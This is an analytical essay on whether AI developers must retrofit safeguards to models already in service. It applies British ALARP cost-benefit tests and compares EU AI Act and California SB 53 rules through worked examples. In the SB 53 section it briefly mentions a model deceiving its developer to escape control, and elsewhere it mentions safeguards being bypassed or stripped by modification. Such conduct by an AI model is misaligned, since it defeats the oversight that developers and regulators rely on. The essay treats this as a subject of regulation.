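Suppose a maintenance company uses an AI model to draft instructions for isolating machines before repairs. Mistakes that its engineers miss cause £30,000 of expected harm a year. A new model would halve this, and testing it for the job would cost £40,000. If the company could otherwise keep the old model for two more years, switching now would prevent £30,000 of harm. The cost is 1.3 times the benefit, which is below a proportion factor of 3, so the company must switch.

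If the supplier is going to withdraw the old model in three months, the company should switch now. It will have to spend £40,000 testing the new model by then anyway, so testing now costs it only three months' interest, about £350 at 3.5% a year, and switching now prevents £3,750 of harm. The full £40,000 is more than ten times that benefit, but only the cost of spending it early counts, as with output that a retrofit only delays. An early closing date weakens the case for a retrofit at an old plant, but the model's withdrawal strengthens the case for early replacement, because the company must pay for the replacement either way.

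Section 6 of the 1974 Act also places duties on anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. In a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, the government said that section 6 applies to AI and machine learning software. The supplier must do whatever testing is needed to ensure the product is safe, but the Act does not specify the tests, so the supplier has to develop them.

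Section 6 was written for things like lathes, which leave the supplier's control on delivery. A company that hosts a model that employers use over the internet can change the model at any time. One could argue that the company supplies the model anew each day and so must keep it up to current standards. It is also unclear how far a general-purpose model counts as an "article for use at work" when its supplier offers the same service to everyone.

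Section 3, which requires employers to protect the public, might reach further, because a developer with staff in Britain is an employer. HSE does not claim to regulate developers on this basis. It lists its roles as regulating AI in the workplaces it covers, regulating AI in the design and supply of workplace machinery and products, and acting where AI affects its work of protecting "people and places". The last role is broad enough to leave open whether HSE could regulate developers under section 3. Even on the widest reading, the Act protects only health and safety, so it would not cover a model that helped criminals commit fraud.

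### The EU deadline for older models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for many products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the main duties of a provider, the company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright compliance policy and publish a summary of the training content. British and American companies have the same duties if they offer the model in the EU.

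Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111, a provider that put a model on the market before then has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The relevant date is when the model first became available in the EU, so a model launched in the United States in 2024 and in Europe in September 2025 counts as new.

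A law firm's comparison of the original and amended texts, Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that the deadline for general-purpose models has not moved. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. In the adopted text, the Council of the EU (2026) rewrote the paragraph on older high-risk systems, a class that includes some AI used in policing and border control, and added one on systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Article 111 now treats older AI in several ways:

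| AI already on the EU market | What its provider must do |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model, on the market before 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| System that generates content, on the market before 2 August 2026 | Comply with the rule on marking AI-generated content by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk system, on the market before the high-risk rules apply (December 2027 or August 2028) | Comply only if its design later changes significantly |
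| High-risk system intended for public authorities | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| Component of certain large EU databases, in service before 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |

The EU AI Act's rule for most high-risk systems already in service, in Article 111, resembles the grandfather clause in IEC 61511 but is more lenient, because it does not require the provider to determine that an old system is safe. It may also discourage improvements, because a significant redesign brings a system under the full rules. The Act's bans, such as those on certain manipulative uses of AI, apply to old and new systems alike.

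The treatment of general-purpose models is closer to the rule for offshore riser valves, because one standard applies to all models and existing ones get extra time to comply. Two identical models that reached the EU market a week apart, on either side of 2 August 2025, have compliance dates two years apart. If the provider withdraws the earlier one in July 2027, that model will never have had to meet the standard. Under the 1974 Act, by contrast, the general duty continues to apply while an operator waits for a statutory deadline.

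### Retraining and disproportionate burden

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. In them, it acknowledged that providers of older models "may face various challenges" in meeting the 2027 deadline (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

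BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that, under the guidelines, a provider does not have to retrain an older model or make it "unlearn" particular data if this is not possible for actions the provider took in the past. The same applies if some information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately burdensome to retrieve. The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its summary of the training content. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final guidelines are more explicit than the draft about what providers of older models must do.

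The reasoning is similar to HSE's. A developer can leave a disputed set of documents out of a new model's training data at little cost. To remove their influence from a finished model, it may have to repeat the training, just as a plant operator would have to dig up a tank to line the ground beneath it. The provider may also have no record of the data, as the operator of an old plant may have no drawings of its pipework.

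But the EU concession covers a narrower range of measures than HSE's. HSE's four factors can apply to any safety measure at an existing plant. The EU concession, as BCLP and Mayer Brown (2025) summarise it, concerns retraining, unlearning and information about training data, and the provider explains its reasons in documents about copyright and data. It does not support a provider that cites cost as a reason not to test an older model with systemic risk or reduce its known risks. Developers can also add many safeguards without retraining, such as filters on requests and answers, limits on who may use the model, and monitoring for misuse.

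The EU test is also easier to satisfy, because the burden need only be disproportionate, not grossly so. This is closer to the test the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wants for Britain. The guidelines give no number equivalent to the proportion factor. HSE also expects partial measures, whereas the EU provider's stated duty is to disclose and justify the gap. Publication is useful because outsiders can check the explanation. A British safety case usually goes to the regulator, and people near the plant may never see the argument for refusing a retrofit.

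The EU concession has a weaker legal basis than the UK's qualification. The words "reasonably practicable" are in the 1974 Act itself, but Article 111(3) of the EU's AI Act makes no exception for cost. The concession comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. A provider that relies on the concession can expect the Commission to respect it when enforcing the AI Act, but a court could read the deadline more strictly.

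### Duties that continue after release

A provider's duties under the AI Act continue after it releases a model. It must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life and assess risks that include those arising from use. It can show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate, or by other means that it argues are adequate. The code therefore works much like relevant good practice in Britain.

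The EU's definition of systemic risk could release some older models from the stricter duties. It covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission must adjust the computing threshold as technology develops. A model could therefore leave the class because newer ones have overtaken it, even though it is as dangerous as before. Under ALARP, by contrast, progress tends to add to the duties of an old plant's owner. The EU approach makes some sense if the newest models create most of the additional danger, since anyone wanting help with an attack would choose the better model. It makes less sense if the older model has weaker safeguards and is still good enough to help with an attack.

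Openly released models are harder still to retrofit. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download a copy and run it without the developer's filters. The developer cannot add a safeguard to those copies, so HSE's first factor, whether a measure is practicable to retrofit at all, clearly applies. The EU AI Act exempts many open models from the documentation duties, but providers of open models with systemic risk must comply in full. For older models with systemic risk, Article 111 requires providers to take "the necessary steps" by August 2027 but does not define them. The provider of an open model can still test it, publish the findings and report incidents.

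Other companies can modify a model without taking on its provider's duties. The Commission considers a company a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, which means more than 10²⁵ operations for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes. A much smaller modification could remove a model's safeguards, so the threshold is a poor guide to whether the modified model needs a new safety assessment.

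Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

### California's rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, has been part of the state's business code since January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenues above $500 million, counting their affiliates. The definition contains no release date, so it includes models that were in service before the law took effect. Some duties attach to every frontier model and others only to new releases:

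| Duty | New or substantially modified model | Model already in service |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a published safety framework (large developers) | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | Yes | Yes, if the developer uses it internally |

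The training total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust a model after its main training. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations is outside the law, but becomes a frontier model if the developer uses another 0.2 × 10²⁶ to improve it. Upgrading an older model can therefore create new duties for its developer, as modifying an old safety trip does for its owner.

The developer writes its own framework, which must describe how the developer identifies capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. The developer must comply with the framework, review it at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

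SB 53 lets the developer decide whether a new safeguard standard covers the models it already serves. If its framework applies the standard to every model, the developer breaks the law by leaving an old one unprotected. It can lawfully leave the old model as it is if the framework covers only future releases, provided it does not mislead anyone about the risk. In Britain the dutyholder also makes the first judgement, but HSE or ONR can reject that judgement and a court can convict the dutyholder.

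The developer also chooses what triggers a new assessment. Its framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The framework must also cover the review of safeguards when the developer decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law requires a yearly review of the framework, but it doesn't require further reviews of a model's safeguards at fixed intervals. A model could therefore stay in service for several years without a fresh assessment, even if outsiders had found new ways to misuse it.

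Incident reports close only part of this gap. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most qualifying incidents involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially increases the risk of catastrophe. If a researcher finds a reliable way around an old model's safeguards and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer need not report it.

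In the findings at the start of the law, the legislature wrote that models behind the frontier may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require more legislation.

The ten subjects that a framework must cover do not include how long the developer will keep a model in service or how much notice it will give before withdrawing one. A business that has built a safety procedure around a particular model may therefore have to rely on its contract for the withdrawal date. The developer's responsibility continues after withdrawal because, under SB 53, storing a frontier model is one of the activities that can create a catastrophic risk.

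## Whether an AI developer may leave a new safeguard to its next model

When a developer finishes a new safeguard, the developer can add it to the model customers are already using or save it for the next one. The EU and California rules leave much of this choice to developers. If the ALARP test applied, whether the developer could wait would depend mainly on how much the safeguard costs to add to the finished model and how long the developer will keep serving that model.

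### Proposals and objections

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, University of York, 2026) contains the proposal closest to this question. It criticises existing safety cases for frontier AI because most cover only the decision to deploy a model. Engineers in other industries start the safety case at the design stage and maintain it until decommissioning. The paper recommends ALARP, with its gross disproportion test, for deciding how much risk reduction is enough. If the safety case lasts as long as the model, the developer has to reconsider its safeguards after release.

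ALARP does not remove the problem of infinite harm from extinction risk, though Feakins and colleagues also think it helps. If a model had even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite. If the expected harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to it, and the developer would have to add every possible safeguard, even to a model with a week left in service. The test is usable only if someone gives the harm a finite value or decides that certain risks are unacceptable regardless of cost.

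*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) presents the tolerability framework, with ALARP in its middle band, as one option for AI and notes that another rule could be used in that band. Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, the paper advises companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do particular dangerous things. These thresholds take no account of a safeguard's cost or a model's remaining life, so a company that applied one to all its models would have to add the required safeguards even to a model in its last month of use.

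Other proposals concern narrower uses of AI. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommends ALARP for high-risk systems as a "third way" between the European Commission's draft, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and the European Parliament's version, which required them to do so "as far as technically feasible". *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), by Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, including HSE staff, applies the test to machine-learning models that support engineering decisions.

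Koessler and colleagues report that critics of ALARP in other industries have called it vague and said that it makes companies too cautious and stifles innovation. Some AI researchers instead worry that weighing costs against benefits protects people too little. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list ALARP among the established criteria for accepting risk, but they consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions made under great uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify.

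In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, says developers should estimate the total risk to society from an approach and halt it if the risk exceeds the expected benefits. This differs from judging whether one more safeguard is worth its cost, so a developer could add every reasonably practicable safeguard and still fail MIRI's test.

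*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends precaution against the argument that regulating AI to reduce existential risk would hold back its benefits. It quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" when nobody can calculate how likely a catastrophe is. The gross disproportion test already includes a margin of safety, but the proportion factors that British regulators use rarely exceed 10.

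### The four factors applied to a model

HSE wrote its four factors for industrial plant, so they apply to AI models only by analogy.

A developer cannot practicably add a safeguard to copies of open weights that other people have already downloaded. HSE limits a dutyholder's assessment to risks that it can control or whose consequences it can mitigate, so the duty would not require the developer to change those copies. It could still stop offering the unprotected version, add the safeguard to any copy it hosts and warn users. Before release, the developer has full control. Since it can never withdraw copies once people have downloaded them, it could not then use a short remaining life as a reason to leave out the safeguard.

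How much more it costs to add a safeguard to an existing model than to a new one depends on where the safeguard acts. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish measures that act on the training data, the model and the system around it. A developer may be able to use the same filter for old and new models. Removing dangerous knowledge is harder. Feakins and colleagues trace a model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons to its training data, which is too large for developers to clean completely.

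The table gives rough judgements, not measurements:

| Where the safeguard acts | Example | Likely retrofit premium | Main installation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the model | Filters, monitoring, limits on access | Small | Blocks legitimate requests |
| On the finished model | Further training to refuse dangerous requests | Moderate | Changes behaviour that customers rely on |
| On the training data | Removing dangerous material and retraining | Close to the cost of a new model | Same as replacing the model |

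For a model, the main installation risk is that the change makes it behave worse or less predictably. Feakins and colleagues give the example of training on people's preferences, which can make a model safer but also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

HSE's distinction between new risks from the same hazard and new risks from a different hazard also matters here. If an update stops a model from giving weapons advice in English but makes it more likely to give that advice in French, the update's benefit is smaller. If the update also makes the model's medical advice worse, the developer has a separate risk to reduce.

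Some side effects of a safeguard do not affect safety, such as when a filter refuses harmless questions from one religious group more often than from others. It is unclear how that unfairness fits into the usual ALARP comparison of risk with money, time and trouble. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) want a proportionate approach to risk reduction in which developers do not achieve safety at the unjustified expense of fairness or human autonomy.

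A developer can limit installation risk by trying an update on a small share of requests first and reversing it if something goes wrong, which a plant operator can rarely do with a blast wall.

A model usually has a much shorter remaining life than a plant, which weakens the case for expensive changes. But that life lasts until the developer stops serving the model. If a successor comes out in six months and the old model stays available for another 18, the old model has two years left. As with ageing reactors, the developer should have to commit to the withdrawal date before relying on it. ONR's default of at least ten more years would be too long for most models, but a regulator could use the longest period the developer has kept an earlier model in service as the default instead.

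### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that adding a safeguard to an old model would cost £10 million and avert £4 million of expected harm a year. With a proportion factor of 3, the developer must be prepared to spend up to £12 million for each year the model stays in service.

| Developer withdraws the old model after | Harm averted | Spending ceiling | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
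| 6 months | £2 million | £6 million | The safeguard may wait for the next model |
| 10 months | £3.3 million | £10 million | Break-even |
| 2 years | £8 million | £24 million | The developer must add the safeguard now |

The break-even point would fall from 30 months with a proportion factor of 1 to three months with a factor of 10.

More realistic assumptions can weaken the case for the safeguard. Suppose building and testing it takes three months, and it has a 1 in 20 chance of introducing a fault that would cause £10 million of harm of the same kind. The two-year ceiling falls to £19.5 million, and the developer must still add the safeguard. If customers also move to the successor, so that the harm from the old model halves every six months, the ceiling falls to £6.75 million and the developer may leave the safeguard to the successor.

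However, the harm may not fall as fast as the number of users, because someone who wants help with a crime has a good reason to stay with the model that lacks the safeguard.

The £10 million may also overstate the cost of adding the safeguard to the old model. Suppose £8 million of it pays for designing the safeguard, which the developer will need for the successor anyway, and only £2 million for fitting it to the old model. Designing it six months earlier costs about £140,000 in interest at 3.5% a year. The added cost is then about £2.1 million, well below the £6 million ceiling for a model with six months left. A developer that promises the safeguard for its next model therefore has a weaker case for refusing to add it now, unless the two models need different designs.

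### The developer's case for waiting

The developer's strongest argument is that its engineers could prevent more harm by working on the successor. Suppose that without the safeguard the successor would cause £20 million of harm a year, and the old model, with a fifth as many users, causes £4 million. If adding the safeguard to the old model delayed the successor's safeguard by three months, the delay would cause £5 million of harm. If the old model has six months left, protecting it would prevent only £2 million of harm, so the engineers should work on the successor first. If it has two years left, protecting it would prevent £8 million, so they should start with the old model.

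ONR accepts a similar argument about priorities at Sellafield, but there the dangerous waste already exists. An AI developer can avoid the £5 million of harm by postponing the successor's release until the safeguard is ready. The lost revenue would be a legitimate cost, but the developer could not claim that the extra harm was unavoidable. It also could not use a shortage of engineers as an excuse if it could hire more, even if they were expensive.

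The calculation already accounts for the old model's remaining life, so a developer should not count the model's likely replacement again as a separate reason not to finish a retrofit. The developer should also have to name a withdrawal date, because frequent new releases do not shorten the old model's life if customers can keep using it.

Another argument for waiting is that a last-minute change to a working model could do more harm than good. This is a good reason to test the change, and sometimes to reject it. The argument is weaker against a filter, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

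### Partial measures and early retirement

A developer that may refuse the full safeguard must still look for something cheaper. Suppose a filter costs £1 million and averts half the harm. Even over six months, it would avert £1 million of harm, equal to its cost, so the developer must add it. The filter would also raise the full safeguard's break-even point from 10 months to 20, but a model with two years left would still need both.

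The developer could also restrict the most dangerous features to customers whose identity it has checked. Di Francesco and colleagues consider a similar compromise for a model that detects defects in X-ray images of welds. An inspector looks only at the welds in which the model has found the more serious kinds of damage. If the only defects were cracks, this would be the best option when more than 87.2% of the welds were sound. A developer could likewise send only the most suspicious requests to human reviewers.

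Retiring the model early can also reduce the risk. The table extends the example over two years. It includes £5 million for the profit the developer would lose by withdrawing the model after six months, and assumes that the successor has the safeguard and causes no harm of this kind.

| Choice | Cost to the developer | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model as it is for two years | £0 | £8 million |
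| Add the filter and serve the model for two years | £1 million | £4 million |
| Withdraw the model after six months | £5 million | £2 million |
| Add the filter and withdraw after six months | £6 million | £1 million |
| Add the full safeguard and serve for two years | £10 million | £0 |

Adding early withdrawal to the filter costs £5 million more and averts another £3 million of harm, so it passes the test. Going from there to the full safeguard costs £4 million more and averts only another £1 million, so it fails at a factor of 3. On this step-by-step comparison, the developer may leave the full safeguard to the next model if it adds the filter and commits to withdrawing the old model after six months. HSE's rule that every option should be compared with the present situation would instead require the full safeguard, because its total cost is only 1.25 times its benefit.

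Retiring a model early looks cheap partly because HSE does not count costs that fall on other people. A hospital that has spent months testing the old model for its own use would have to test the successor too, and the developer could leave that expense out of its calculation. A regulator that encouraged early retirement should at least require enough notice for customers to switch safely.

The developer could also defer the safeguard repeatedly, promising it for the successor and then, when the successor is nearly ready, for the model after that. Each delay might look reasonable over six months, as successive life extensions do at an old plant. HSE tells dutyholders to consider the full picture of a risk and not just "a slice of time". The successor is also a new design, so its developer cannot cite the extra cost of retrofitting to justify leaving out a safeguard it has known about since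 the design stage. If the successor comes out without the safeguard, the developer should have to reconsider the old model as well, because it can no longer justify waiting for the successor.

### No reliable accident frequencies

Di Francesco and colleagues could estimate the risk of their weld model because they had tested it on 246 images with known answers. It classified two of 64 cracked welds as sound. They could also assign a cost to each kind of mistake. For frontier AI, Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that there was little data from past incidents, so analysts had to rely mostly on modelling and expert judgement. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is still no consensus on the best methods. Engineers can specify and bound the ways a nuclear plant might fail, but they can't do this for a general-purpose model in an open-ended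 environment.

Suppose a safeguard would remove a 1 in a million chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. On average it would avert one death a year, a benefit worth £2 million. With a factor of 10 and six months of service left, the ceiling would be £10 million, the price of the safeguard in the example. If the probability estimate could be 100 times too high or too low, the ceiling could be between £100,000 and £1 billion.

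Under British law this uncertainty would count against waiting, because the dutyholder bears the burden of proof. HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences.

In practice, uncertainty could help a developer that wants to wait, because the developer estimates the risk and benefits from a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

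The estimate also depends on competitors. If three-quarters of the people who would misuse the old model would simply switch to a competitor's, the safeguard averts £1 million of harm a year instead of £4 million. The two-year ceiling falls to £6 million, and the developer may wait. But if every developer made the same calculation, together they would leave in place harm that they could have prevented by all acting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that measuring risk against shifting baselines, such as competitors' models, could let the total risk rise without anyone noticing. A common rule for all developers would avoid this problem, much as the 1999 regulations did for train protection.

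### No agreed good practice

Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI lacks the established regulations and industry standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. This helps a developer that wants to wait for its next model, because an inspector could not show that the old model falls short of an agreed standard. However, the developer also could not avoid the full analysis by showing that it had followed one.

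The developer's work on the safeguard for its next model is some evidence of what is practicable, but inspectors could not treat the safeguard as good practice until HSE had recognised it as such. If HSE did so after several developers had adopted it, a developer would need a specific justification for keeping any older model in service without it.

### Millions of users

Many safeguards cost about the same to design for a thousand users as for a million, while the harm they prevent grows with use. This is a reason to add a safeguard to an old model rather than wait for the next one, especially if the old model is popular.

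However, the proportion factor depends largely on the risk to each person. In the example, £4 million of harm a year is equivalent to two deaths. Among 20 million users, that is a risk of 1 in 10 million a year for each, well inside the broadly acceptable region. If a regulator therefore used a factor of 1, the two-year ceiling would be £8 million, and the developer could leave the £10 million safeguard to its next model.

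HSE would give the harm more weight if many people could die at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. This extra weight would not apply to users who die separately, so a regulator that wanted to protect them would have to consider the total number of deaths as well as the risk to each user.

### Harm that may be catastrophic

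The possibility of catastrophe is the strongest reason not to wait. At a factor of 10, the developer in the example could leave the safeguard to its next model only if it withdrew the old model within three months. If the risk were unacceptable, the developer would have to protect, restrict or withdraw the model almost regardless of cost, even if the model had only a few months of service left.

Some opponents of weighing costs want certain risks ruled out altogether. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit the weapons instead of managing their risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that regulators set thresholds for intolerable risk and that companies show that their models stay within them. This proposal is compatible with the British framework, which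 also has an unacceptable region.

Deciding where that region begins is difficult. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. One regulator could therefore allow a developer to wait six months while another ordered it to withdraw the model immediately.
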